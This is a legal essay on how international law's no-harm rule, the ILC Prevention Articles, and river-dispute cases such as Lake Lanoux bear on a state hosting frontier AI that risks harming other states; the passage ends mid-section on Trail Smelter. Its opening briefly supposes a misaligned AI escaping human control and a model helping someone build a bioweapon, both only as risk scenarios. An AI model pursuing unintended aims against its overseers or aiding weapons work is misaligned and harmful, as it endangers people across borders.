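# Balancing a State's Right to Develop AI Against the Risk to Other States

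## The states involved, the risk and the duty to prevent harm

International law leaves each state largely free to decide what its companies and laboratories may build at home, but it also obliges each state to prevent activities on its territory from doing significant harm to other states. Both rules are hard to apply to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The states where companies build these models receive most of the income and have the most say over how carefully they are built, while the danger extends well beyond those states' borders.

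Very few states are in that position. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the leading models, and most other countries use systems they had no part in designing. A serious failure could reach those countries in several ways. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a campaign group's summary of model legislation, gives the example of an AI model that helps someone develop a bioweapon. A pathogen released in one country can spread to the rest. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on states' duty to regulate AI, also covers humans losing control of a misaligned system, one that pursues aims its makers never intended. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, points to more ordinary causes: developers deploy the same systems worldwide, the data infrastructure crosses borders, and states differ widely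 in their capacity to oversee them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global*, AI has already caused harm across borders, though nothing so far comes near a catastrophe.

### The no-harm rule

The no-harm rule is a state's duty not to let its territory become a source of significant harm to others. Its best-known statement is Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference on the environment in 1972. Under Principle 21, states have "the sovereign right to exploit their own natural resources" under their own environmental policies, and a responsibility to ensure that activities within their jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states or of areas beyond any state's jurisdiction. Both a government that wants to host a risky project and a neighbor worried about it can therefore cite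 the principle. Principle 2 of the Rio Declaration of 1992 repeats this wording and adds developmental policies to environmental ones.

The rule predates the Stockholm Declaration. In 1941 the *Trail Smelter* tribunal, ruling on fumes that had drifted from a Canadian smelter into the US state of Washington, held that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, where the evidence of injury is clear. In 1949 the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, held in *Corfu Channel*, a case about mines in Albanian waters that had damaged British warships, that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. In *Pulp Mills* (2010) the Court said that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage to another state's environment.

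The Court reviewed these cases in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It applied the duty to prevent harm to greenhouse gases, whose effects are global and result from many sources combined. In doing so, it rejected some governments' argument that the duty covers only direct cross-border harm, as in the smelter case.

All this is customary international law, which develops from what states generally do and accept as law. It binds a state whether or not the state has signed a treaty. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, gives the example that customary law on climate change will still bind the United States after it leaves the Paris Agreement. Foster also notes that advisory opinions are not binding but often clarify law that is.

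The rule is difficult to apply to AI because the modern cases concern the environment, while the worst AI scenarios involve people dying. Penelope Ridings, whom the International Law Commission appointed in 2025 to study the subject, asked in a lecture on the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast whether the Court has opened the door to a general customary duty not to harm other states' rights and interests. The commentary at Just Security holds only that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they let developers build and deploy AI agents on their territory.

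*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* relies instead on human rights law. It argues that a state's duty to protect life applies whatever form the threat takes, so it covers AI, and that the duty extends to threats that arise at home and kill people abroad. To support the extension abroad, the paper cites the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which was considering environmental damage, so the difficulty of relying on environmental law partly remains. *Corfu Channel* is probably better support because it did not concern pollution. When the International Court of Justice summarized governments' arguments in 2025, it cited that case for a general no-harm principle from which the environmental duty derives.

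### The Prevention Articles and their legal force

The most detailed general text on what the rule requires is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), or the Prevention Articles. The Commission is a body of legal experts through which the UN General Assembly promotes the codification and development of international law. Pemmaraju (2023), the third of the special rapporteurs who led the drafting, recounts its history in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. The Commission took up the subject in 1978. Its first rapporteur, Robert Quentin-Baxter, wanted rules that would regulate dangerous activities "without recourse to prohibition", and the finished text still reflects that aim. In 2001 the Commission completed 19 articles in the form of a framework convention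 and recommended them to the General Assembly, which took note of them.

No treaty has followed. In November 2022, the UN General Assembly's legal committee approved a resolution that again commends the Articles to governments and invites their views on a possible convention (UN General Assembly, *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities*, 2022). The Assembly will return to the item at its 82nd session, which opens in 2027.

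The Articles are therefore not binding as a text, but some of their content binds all states because it restates customary law, and governments disagree about how much. In the debate of October 2022, recorded in the UN General Assembly's *Summary record of the 18th meeting* (2023), the US delegate wanted states to treat the Articles as "non-binding standards". Egypt's delegate called the duty in Article 3, to take all appropriate measures against significant transboundary harm, an established customary rule. Chile, Micronesia and the small island states said parts of the text reflected customary law, while Iran considered most of it a proposal for new law. Yet Iran's delegate also accepted that states have a general duty of due diligence to prevent or minimize harm across borders, which is most of what Article 3 contains.

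Pemmaraju goes further, writing that court decisions have made the principles behind the Articles part of customary law. As a former rapporteur on the Articles, he is not a neutral judge of them, but his claim is well supported for Article 3, because the International Court of Justice quoted the Commission's commentary on that article in 2025 when it explained how much care states owe. Other articles do not necessarily have the same standing, including Article 10, which lists factors for balancing the interests of the states concerned. The law may also become more precise. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace*, from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), reports that the Commission added due diligence to its work programme in 2025 and that Ridings delivered a first report in April 2026.

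### State A, State B and the meaning of risk

A hypothetical example illustrates the definitions. State A hosts a frontier AI project that everyone expects to raise incomes tenfold in State A and by 10 percent in State B. The project also has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone in both states. Any real government will have far less precise estimates.

State A is the State of origin, the state that has the risky activity in its territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control. Territory is the main test. More than one state might have jurisdiction, for example if a company headquartered in one country trained its models in another, and each would then have to comply. State B is a "State likely to be affected" under the Articles, shortened here to "affected State". It need not border State A. There can be any number of affected States, and a risk of human extinction would make every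 other state one of them.

Article 1 confines the Articles to activities that international law does not prohibit. This helps State B, which can demand precautions without first proving that the project is illegal and can still argue later that it was. But the Commission said explicitly that an affected State gets no veto. The Articles also cover only harm caused by an activity's "physical consequences", which excludes the effects of monetary or socio-economic policy. This discussion assumes that harm from frontier AI can qualify.

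The Articles define harm as harm to persons, property or the environment, so they cover human deaths directly, unlike the Court's environmental cases. Significant harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. It must have a real detrimental effect on something like health, industry or agriculture, measurable by objective standards. States have to tolerate smaller effects from each other. The death of a whole population is clearly significant harm, so in State B's case the argument will be about the risk.

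Under Article 2(a), risk includes both a high probability of causing significant harm and a low probability of causing disastrous harm. The Commission considers the "combined effect" of an accident's probability and the damage it would do. Both a factory that is almost certain to pollute a river downstream and a reactor that is extremely unlikely to melt down can qualify. A very small chance of significant but not disastrous harm does not count, because otherwise the duty would apply to virtually everything a state does.

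The Commission had a name for activities of the reactor kind. An ultra-hazardous activity is one whose danger rarely materializes but is grave when it does. State A's project belongs there, although one chance in twenty is not even all that low. The Commission gave no formula for the combined effect. The simplest would be to multiply, and for every million inhabitants a 5 percent chance of killing them all then comes to 50,000 expected deaths:

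0.05 × 1,000,000 = 50,000

It would take an extraordinarily dirty factory to match that.

The 5 percent figure is open to question, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to base it on, and State A's engineers may sincerely believe the true figure is zero. The Articles address this by treating risk objectively, as what a properly informed observer saw or should have seen. An activity can therefore involve risk even if its developer underestimates the danger or is unaware of it. But if no informed observer could have known of the danger, harm that does occur does not prove that there was a risk. An activity can also become risky later, when scientists discover a weakness that nobody had noticed.

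None of this produces a number for AI, but it stops State A from relying on its own optimism. The International Court of Justice took a similar position in 2025, when it agreed with the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that a state falls short of due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", even where the science is incomplete.

### What the State of origin owes

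Article 3 applies once an activity involves a risk in this sense. The State of origin must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm to other states. If full prevention is impossible, it must at least minimize the risk, which the Commission explained as reducing the possibility of harm to the lowest point.

The standard is due diligence, which depends on how the state behaved and not on whether harm occurred. A state that took every appropriate measure has not broken the duty even if disaster follows, while a careless state may have broken it even if nothing happens. The case of the careless state is the important one for State B. The Commission preferred prevention to compensation because money often cannot restore what an accident destroyed, and if State A's project goes wrong, nobody in either state will be left to pay or receive compensation.

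The care required of a state depends on the danger. Ultra-hazardous activities call for "a much higher standard of care" in making policy and more vigorous enforcement. In a passage the Court quoted in 2025, the Commission also expected more of a state with a developed economy and strong institutions than of a poor one. The states that host frontier AI have ample money and expertise, so they will find it hard to plead incapacity. They also have to keep up with the technology, because precautions that were reasonable a few years ago may no longer be enough.

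A state also cannot measure its diligence by its own usual practice. The Commission drew here on the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, which concerned warships that Britain had failed to stop from leaving its ports for the Confederate side in the American Civil War. Britain argued that due diligence meant the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The tribunal leaned toward the American view that diligence should be proportionate to the magnitude of the subject, and it faulted Britain for overlooking a neutral state's obligation to amend its laws when they were too weak. If State A told State B that its regulators had no legal power over AI laboratories, State B could reply that State A should have given them that power.

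The laboratories are mostly private companies. The duty requires the government to adopt and apply a regulatory framework for them, but not to run them. Under Article 6, the state must also make the activity subject to its prior authorization. Foster finds the duty to regulate private actors throughout the climate opinion and calls it the opinion's "golden thread".

Suppose State A licenses the project, inspects it and orders every safeguard anyone can think of, but the chance that the project will kill everyone is still 5 percent. The wording of Article 3 does not settle whether the project may then go ahead, and it is disputed whether the balancing of interests under Articles 9 and 10 can excuse the remaining risk.

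## What a state's right to develop AI consists of

If State B asks State A to stop its project, State A will answer that it has a right to develop AI. "Right" can mean two different things, which the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished in 1913. State A has a liberty to build frontier AI if no rule forbids it. It has a claim-right if other states also owe it a duty not to obstruct the work. A liberty is much weaker, because other legal duties limit it and State B remains free to refuse to sell State A chips. With a claim-right, State A could say that this refusal broke the law.

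States have the liberty to develop AI, but they mostly lack a claim-right to do so. The exception is a general protection against force and coercion, which covers a country's data centers just as it covers its other facilities.

### The freedom presumed in *Lotus*

The usual authority for the liberty is *Lotus* (1927), a judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. The French steamer *Lotus* had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch. France argued that Turkey needed a rule permitting the prosecution. The judges split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The court held that France had to find a rule against the prosecution, because restrictions on the independence of states cannot "be presumed".

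No treaty or customary rule forbids a state to host frontier AI as such. On the *Lotus* approach, State A may therefore host it.

Some lawyers think the *Lotus* presumption is out of date. When the International Court of Justice advised in 2010 that Kosovo's declaration of independence had not violated international law, Judge Bruno Simma criticized the Court for inferring permission directly from the absence of a prohibition. More important for AI, the Court also observed that an act can be consistent with international law without being the exercise of a right that international law confers. So even if the presumption applies in full, it gives State A only a liberty to develop AI, and it gives State B the same liberty to decide whom to trade with.

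State A has some claim-rights. Under *Lotus*, a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory without permission, so State B cannot send police to close the laboratory. The UN Charter forbids the use of force, so State B may not bomb the data center. A customary rule against intervention also protects a state from coercion over matters it is free to decide, such as its economic system. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken that rule by arming and training rebels, but it declined to treat American cuts in aid and a trade embargo as a breach. State B may therefore stop supplying the data center unless a treaty says otherwise.

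The rule against intervention also protects only those choices that a state is free to make. If State A owes its neighbors a duty to reduce a danger, the rule does not protect a decision not to reduce it.

### Resources, development and science

Three other bodies of law could in principle give State A a stronger right. The best established is permanent sovereignty over natural resources. Newly independent countries pressed for this principle because foreign companies often owned their mines and oil fields. The UN General Assembly declared it in resolution 1803 of 1962, and the International Court of Justice called it customary law in 2005. The principle fits AI badly because State A can invoke it for the gas and water its data centers use, but not for a trained model or the engineers who made it.

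The Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States, a General Assembly resolution of 1974, comes closer because it extends permanent sovereignty to a state's "economic activities", which would cover an AI industry. But the Charter is not binding, and the United States was one of six countries that voted against it. The Charter also makes states responsible for ensuring that activities under their control do not damage the environment of other states.

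The Declaration on the Right to Development, which the General Assembly adopted in 1986, calls development "an inalienable human right" and says that states have the right and the duty to formulate national development policies. A government could reasonably include AI in such a policy, but the right to development itself belongs to individuals and peoples. The people of State B hold it as much as the people of State A, and they would lose it if State A's AI killed them. The Declaration also tells states to cooperate in removing obstacles to development, which is its closest provision to a duty not to obstruct. A poor country that cannot get access to AI can invoke that provision more convincingly than a rich country that wants to build the next model. The Declaration is not binding, and the United States cast the only vote against it.

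Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights binds the states that have ratified it. It recognizes everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications" and requires those states to respect the freedom needed for scientific research. China has ratified the Covenant, while the United States has signed but not ratified it. Here too, the rights belong to people. A researcher in State A might cite Article 15 against a government that closed a laboratory without good reason, and someone in State B might cite it to ask for a larger share of the benefits than a 10 percent rise in income. The article provides much less guidance on what one government may demand of another.

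In a 2020 general comment on the right to science, the UN committee that monitors the Covenant endorsed precaution where a policy might cause unacceptable harm, including threats to human life, and the science is uncertain. State A therefore cannot rely on the right to science in Article 15 and ignore the possibility that its project will kill everyone.

### What an explicit right looks like

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, shows how states have written protection for a right to a dangerous technology. Article IV refers to the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination". It identifies the activity and the states that hold the right. It also places a duty on other parties, since all of them undertake to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information.

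The conditions are just as explicit. The use must be peaceful and must conform to Articles I and II, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and states with nuclear weapons promise not to help them do so. Article III requires the states without weapons to accept international safeguards on their nuclear material. The right has also been subject to outside control, even though the treaty calls it "inalienable". Iran has long maintained that Article IV covers uranium enrichment, which the United States disputes. In 2006 the UN Security Council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment despite Iran's claim.

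An advocate for State A could reply that Article IV did not create the right. The article provides that nothing in the treaty affects the right, so the right must already have existed, and states might have a similar right to AI without any treaty. This is a fair reading of the wording, but the earlier right was probably just the ordinary freedom to build reactors, which is the *Lotus* liberty. The NPT added a promise of help, which the states without nuclear weapons got in a bargain that included inspections. No government has made such a bargain over frontier AI. State A can still claim the liberty, but it cannot use Article IV to claim a right to help without accepting similar conditions.

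### What governments say they are entitled to

China comes closest to asserting a claim-right. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt the supply chain. The obvious target is American export controls on advanced chips, which China had challenged at the World Trade Organization in December 2022. But a complaint there rests on trade treaties and doesn't need a general right to AI. The Initiative states what China thinks the rules should be, and equal rights would also help countries with far less computing power than China.

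The United States has concentrated on keeping outside bodies from regulating it. It declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. That September, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. In legal terms, the United States claims that nobody can impose new AI obligations on it without its agreement. This is correct for treaties, but it does not remove obligations under customary law, including the no-harm rule.

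The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The first, which the United States proposed in March, promotes safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development and covers only non-military uses. It calls on states not to use AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. The second, which China proposed and the Assembly adopted in July, calls for more help for developing countries in building their AI capacity and for a non-discriminatory business environment. Each of the two main States of origin has therefore sponsored language that the other can cite against it. Neither resolution is binding or requires a state with advanced chips or models to share them.

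For most other governments, the practical problem is access. According to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, India and many countries in the Global South judge AI governance by who can use frontier models and on what terms. The declaration from India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 also emphasizes spreading the benefits of AI through voluntary cooperation. A right to use someone else's model is much easier to reconcile with the safety of third countries than a right to build a more dangerous one.

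China and the United States, the two governments with the most at stake, have started to deal with each other directly. In May 2026, a Chinese spokesperson quoted in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) called them "two leading AI powers" that should promote both the development and the governance of AI. After a summit in Washington in September, they agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents, Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*.

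Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account doesn't mention guardrails, a term that comes from press reports of what Trump said. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) uses "minimum guardrails" and other reports use "joint guardrails", but none gives details. Trump also warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

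In a television interview the next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the most specific result, an agreement that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said that American laboratories need to keep their technological lead. Days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies can rent.

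The US chip restrictions are hard to reconcile with a shared belief in a claim-right to develop AI. The United States evidently thinks it may obstruct Chinese AI development while discussing safety with China, and China objects to the obstruction. The two countries do seem to agree that each is at liberty to develop AI, since neither has accepted that the other can tell it to stop, but other states were not part of their discussions.

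### The argument from sovereignty

A government in State A's position could put its case like this:

1. A state may do anything that international law does not forbid.
2. International law does not forbid the development of frontier AI.
3. State A may therefore develop it.
4. A state does not have to answer to other states for what it may lawfully do on its own territory.
5. State B therefore has no legal basis for demanding precautions, however worried it is.

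The argument is right that State A is free to develop AI. *Lotus* is open to dispute, but most governments accept something like it, and there is no ban on frontier AI. Its mistake is to claim that a lawful activity at home does not concern other states. The Prevention Articles cover only activities that international law does not prohibit, so by proving that its project is lawful, State A shows only that it meets one of the conditions for the Articles to apply.

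Their preamble refers to permanent sovereignty over natural resources, then adds that states' freedom to carry on or permit activities in their territory "is not unlimited". In its commentary, the International Law Commission accepts that states may authorize activities "in response to the needs of their populations", but says they must take other states' interests into account. A tenfold rise in income certainly responds to the needs of State A's population, but State A must still take into account State B's interest in survival.

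Governments had asked for both halves of that preamble. The United Nations' *International liability for injurious consequences* (2000) collects five governments' comments on an earlier draft. In August 1999, France noted that the draft had dropped the 1996 version's article on states' freedom of action and its limits. It suggested saying, perhaps in the preamble, that this freedom is subject to the obligation to prevent significant transboundary harm or minimize the risk of it. In March 2000, Turkey complained that the draft left out states' sovereignty over their natural resources, and called the omission "a fundamental deficiency".

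The drafters debated how to strike this balance. In July 2000 Pemmaraju, then the special rapporteur, proposed a preamble that would at least partly satisfy states that had stressed the right to development and the limits to their freedom. A draft report of the International Law Commission (2000) records one comment that the preamble "came down too heavily on the side of freedom of action" and might also mention the maxim that you should use your property so as not to injure your neighbor's. The final version does not include the maxim.

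The 2000 draft also cited the Declaration on the Right to Development, and the final preamble does not. The omission has little significance, because the draft was a General Assembly resolution, in which the Assembly would naturally recall its own earlier resolutions, whereas the final preamble is written on behalf of the states that would join a treaty. The preamble also refers to the right to development indirectly, by recalling the Rio Declaration, which includes it as Principle 3. Still, nothing in the preamble gives State A a right to develop that overrides the interests of others.

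State A can fairly object that a preamble to a non-binding text imposes no obligations. The final wording is also vaguer than what France wanted, because "not unlimited" does not specify the limit. But the duty of prevention does not depend on the preamble. State A would have to show that the custom behind the duty does not extend to AI, which it cannot do merely by repeating that it is sovereign.

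State A could make the more modest argument that it owes precautions but the final decision belongs to it. This is broadly right about who decides, since the Articles give affected States no veto, but it does not make every decision by State A lawful.

### The latecomers' complaint

The sovereignty argument is more sympathetic coming from a country that has not yet industrialized than from State A. Turkey argued in its 2000 comments that states already industrialized when the rules arrived would only have to show due diligence in managing their existing enterprises. Developing states, it said, would have to go through the full procedure for every new project, with authorization, impact assessment, public information, consultation and possibly suspension. Turkey thought this could create "a kind of discrimination between developed and developing States".

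Turkey's complaint was overstated as a reading of the text, but it had merit in practice. The Articles extend the authorization requirement to existing activities and call for states to review permits they have already granted, so an old chemical plant gets no formal exemption. But a government is much less willing to close a working factory than to refuse permission for a new one, and the countries that industrialized early keep the wealth they made before impact assessments were expected.

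For frontier AI, part of the complaint is reversed, because the United States and China would face the procedure first and most often. The technology changes so quickly that nearly every important project is new, and the Articles also require authorization for any major change to an existing activity. A country training a model well behind the frontier would probably add less danger, and its project might carry too little risk for the Articles to apply.

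The latecomers' argument is strongest against a freeze. If governments agreed that nobody may build models more capable than today's best, and that nobody new may build models as capable as those, the companies that got there first would keep their position and everyone else would have to buy from them. The NPT similarly let the five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them, and asked the rest to give up the option partly in return for Article IV's promise of peaceful nuclear technology.

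This is a good reason to give latecomers cheap access to AI, help with safety testing and a say in the rules, but not to let them take fewer precautions against a catastrophe. A pathogen designed with a poor country's model would be just as deadly to its neighbors as one designed with a rich country's, and many of those neighbors are likely to be poor as well. The Commission expected less of poor states but did not release them from the duty. The United States can hardly claim to be a latecomer to AI. China could say that chip controls hold it back, but that is a complaint about its competitor and gives it no better claim to put third countries at risk.

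## What an equitable balance of interests is and when states must seek it

State A makes the final decision about its project, but under the Prevention Articles it must first consult State B if State B asks. Under Article 9, the aim of the talks is to find "solutions based on an equitable balance of interests". This means precautions that both governments could accept as fair, considering what the project is worth to State A and what it might do to State B. An equitable balance need not be an equal one, and there is no formula for finding it.

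The idea of an equitable balance of interests comes from disputes over rivers, where two states want the same water and neither can have all of it. It fits AI less well, because State B has no claim to a share of State A's project and mainly wants to keep its people alive.

### Origins in river disputes

The International Law Commission illustrated the balance with a dispute over the Danube, which loses much of its water through cracks in its bed soon after leaving the Black Forest. Most of that water resurfaces as the source of the Aach, which belongs to the Rhine basin. Württemberg and Prussia, downstream on the Danube, sued Baden, which controlled the stretch above them and also contained the Aach. They complained that Baden was contributing to the loss. It had refused to let a factory owner seal the cracks behind a weir and had stopped people farther downstream from plugging the holes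 themselves.

The judgment is *Völkerrecht im Verhältnis deutscher Länder untereinander* (1927), which lawyers call *Donauversinkung*, "the sinking of the Danube". The Staatsgerichtshof, the Weimar Republic's court for disputes between German states, found no German statute that settled the matter, so it turned to international law. It held that no state may substantially impair another's use of a shared river. To apply that rule, the court said, one must weigh the states' legitimate interests fairly, considering both the absolute size of the damage to one state and how it compares with the benefit to the other.

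The court upheld part of the claim. Württemberg and Prussia had to accept whatever water the Danube lost naturally, because the rule covers only human interference. Baden could not defend itself by citing the rights of private water users along the Aach. If those rights conflicted with Baden's international duties, they had to give way, and Baden would have to settle the matter with its own citizens. By the same reasoning, State A could not answer State B by saying it had already licensed its laboratories.

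One weakness of the case as a precedent for relations between foreign countries is that the Staatsgerichtshof said German states owed each other more consideration than complete strangers would, because they belonged to one nation.

The Commission also cited two US Supreme Court cases in which the comparison went against the state that complained. In *Kansas v. Colorado* (1907), Kansas objected that irrigation in Colorado was draining the Arkansas River. The Court agreed that parts of Kansas had suffered, but it considered the harm small compared with the farmland Colorado had gained. It dismissed the case but left Kansas free to sue again if Colorado took much more water. In *Washington v. Oregon* (1936), the Court refused to cut back long-established irrigation in Oregon because doing so would have ruined farmers there and helped users in Washington little.

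So a state can suffer real damage and still lose its case under this kind of test. But the farmers in Kansas lost some of their water and could return to court, which State B could not do after the kind of loss it fears.

### How the test reached the Prevention Articles

Robert Quentin-Baxter, the first rapporteur, wanted to apply the idea to dangerous activities in general. According to his successor's *Preliminary report on international liability for injurious consequences* (Barboza, 1985), Quentin-Baxter thought it impossible either to prohibit useful activities that might injure other countries or to let them proceed regardless. He found a "balance of interest test" in Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration. This is a generous reading, since Principle 21 contains a right and a responsibility but no provision for trading one against the other.

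The duty of care in his scheme was correspondingly mild. It obliged a state to take account of other states' interests but not to prohibit anything. According to Barboza, some members of the Commission doubted the value of procedures that a state of origin could neglect without incurring responsibility. The final text is firmer. By 2001 the Commission accepted that a state may be responsible for failing in its duty of prevention, even though the activity itself remains lawful.

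Quentin-Baxter's 1982 outline included a long list of factors for balancing interests, which Barboza turned into a draft article in 1990. Later drafts shortened the list, and one of the factors removed was the affected State's own share in the activity's benefits. The final list mentions only advantages for the State of origin, but it is not exhaustive, so State A could still bring up the 10 percent rise in incomes that State B expects.

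The Commission's immediate model for Article 10 was Article 6 of the Watercourses Convention, a treaty on sharing international rivers that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1997 and came into force in 2014. The treaty entitles each state along a river to an equitable and reasonable share of the river's use. Article 6 lists factors for determining that share, such as the population that depends on the river in each state, the effects of one state's use on the others, and the available alternatives. No factor has a fixed weight in either article.

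Article 10 of the Watercourses Convention gives "special regard" to vital human needs, such as drinking water, when uses of a river conflict. The Prevention Articles contain no such priority. State B could still propose it in consultations, because the states may take any relevant factor into account and survival is a vital human need.

### Consultations under Article 9

States usually consult after one has warned the other of a risk. Before State A authorizes the project, it must assess the possible harm to other countries. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, State A must notify State B, send it the technical information behind the assessment, and wait up to six months for State B's reply before deciding. Either state can then request consultations.

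If State A instead decides that there is no risk it needs to notify, State B can ask it to reconsider, provided State B has reasonable grounds and documents them. The Commission wanted "more than a vague and unsubstantiated apprehension". For frontier AI, the laboratories' own published test results might be enough. If State A still sees no duty to notify, it must explain why in writing. If the explanation does not satisfy State B, State A must promptly enter into consultations.

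In this second situation, State B can also ask State A, while the talks continue, to introduce feasible precautions and, "where appropriate", to suspend the activity for a reasonable period. This is the closest the Articles come to letting State B stop the project, though any suspension would be temporary. State B can make these requests only if State A gave no notification, so a government that properly warns its neighbors is less likely to face them.

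The two states begin consultations by agreeing on a time limit, and both must take part in good faith. The Commission applied a standard that the International Court of Justice set in the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969, under which talks are not meaningful if a party "insists upon its own position without contemplating any modification of it". State A would fail this standard if it had fixed the launch date and would discuss only the press release. State B might also fail it if it rejected every safeguard without reading it.

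Under Article 9, the talks are about preventive measures. The states should look first for measures that avoid any risk of significant harm and, if there are none, for measures that minimize it. The balance is therefore primarily a way of choosing precautions, and State A cannot treat it as a decision about whether its benefits outweigh State B's safety. But the talks can also address the activity itself, because one factor in Article 10 is the possibility of replacing the activity with a different one. For example, State B could propose that State A build a less capable model.

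If the talks fail, State A may still authorize the project, but it must take State B's interests into account. Its decision is also "without prejudice to the rights of any State likely to be affected", so State B can continue to argue that State A's precautions fall short of Article 3 or that the project is illegal for some other reason.

The Articles are of little help in enforcing any of this. If a dispute continues, either state can insist on an impartial fact-finding commission, with members from both states and a chair from another country. The commission could examine whether 5 percent is a sensible estimate of the risk. The states would have to consider its recommendations in good faith but would not have to follow them.

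Part of this procedure binds states even if they don't accept the Articles. In 2015, the International Court of Justice ruled on disputes between Costa Rica and Nicaragua over works along their border. It held that a state whose assessment confirms a risk of significant transboundary harm must notify the potentially affected state and, where necessary to work out preventive measures, consult it in good faith. The case concerned environmental harm, so applying the ruling to AI is open to the same dispute as applying the no-harm rule. The Court also did not adopt an equitable balance of interests as the aim of consultation, so the duty to consult is better established than the duty to seek that balance.

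### Why the affected State has no veto

The Commission relied heavily on the Arbitral Tribunal's decision in *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957). The lake is in the French Pyrenees, and its water flowed naturally into the River Carol and on to Spain, where farmers used it for irrigation. France wanted to raise the lake's capacity from 17 to 70 million cubic meters with a dam, send the water down the other side of the mountains to generate electricity, and return an equal amount to the Carol by tunnel, upstream of the Spanish canal. Spain argued that an 1866 treaty and general international law both required France to obtain Spain's agreement.

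The Arbitral Tribunal disagreed. It reasoned that requiring prior agreement would give Spain a right to block France's use of its own territory, even by "unconditional and arbitrary opposition", and it would accept so serious a restriction on sovereignty only on clear and convincing evidence. It found no such evidence in the treaty or in custom, and noted that the drafters of a 1923 convention on hydraulic power had considered making agreement compulsory and rejected the idea.

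The tribunal held that France still had to respect Spain's rights and take Spain's other interests into account. Only Spain could judge what its interests were, so France could not dismiss them by declaring them safe. France also had to give those interests a reasonable place in its final plan, even if the talks broke down because Spain refused to compromise.

France's offers had improved over the years. It first offered compensation but no water, then the return of part of the water, and by 1954 the return of all of it. In 1955 it guaranteed a minimum of 20 million cubic meters a year. In 1956 it offered to time the flow to suit Spanish irrigation and to keep a reserve for very dry years. The Spanish delegation replied that any diversion was unacceptable and that there was therefore no point in discussing volumes. The tribunal found that France had done enough.

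State B should ask for specific safeguards even if it would prefer no project at all. The Arbitral Tribunal judged the French plan partly by the interests Spain had raised and by what each side was willing to give up to protect them. If State B only objects to the project, State A has less to respond to. But if stopping is the only measure that would reduce the danger, asking State A to stop cannot be bad faith.

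The case supports State A less than it first appears to. Spain would have lost no water, because France planned to return what it diverted. According to the tribunal, nobody had clearly claimed that the works would create an abnormal risk, whereas State B would be claiming such a risk. The tribunal also did not decide what would happen if an upstream state altered a river in a way that did serious harm, because France's plan would not. The Commission extended the absence of a veto to every activity the Articles cover, including ultra-hazardous ones, although it took the principle from a case in which the neighbor would lose no water.

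State A might also cite the Arbitral Tribunal's response to Spain's worry that France would be able to cut off the water deliberately. The tribunal said that no rule forbids a state to acquire the physical means of injuring a neighbor, so long as it does not use them unlawfully. It added that modern technology constantly gives states such means, and that the law had not so far required them to get permission from whoever might feel threatened. This responds fairly well to a complaint that State A might turn its AI into a weapon against State B, but not to a complaint that State A might lose control of the system, because the tribunal considered accidents separately and assumed that the dam was as safe as others of its kind.

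The *Pulp Mills* judgment of 2010 confirms the general approach. Uruguay had authorized two mills on a river it shares with Argentina before the negotiation period ended, and the International Court of Justice held that this broke the treaty between them. But once that period had ended without agreement, Uruguay could build at its own risk. State A could go ahead in much the same way, but a court might later find that it had no right to.

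### *Trail Smelter* and a project that continued under controls

When consultations succeed, the activity usually continues under conditions. The best-documented example is the Trail smelter in British Columbia, which processed zinc and lead about seven miles from the US border. Its sulfur dioxide damaged trees, soil and crops in the state of Washington, according to a summary from UNEP, the UN's environment program. In 1931 a joint US-Canadian commission recommended compensation and a reduction in the fumes.

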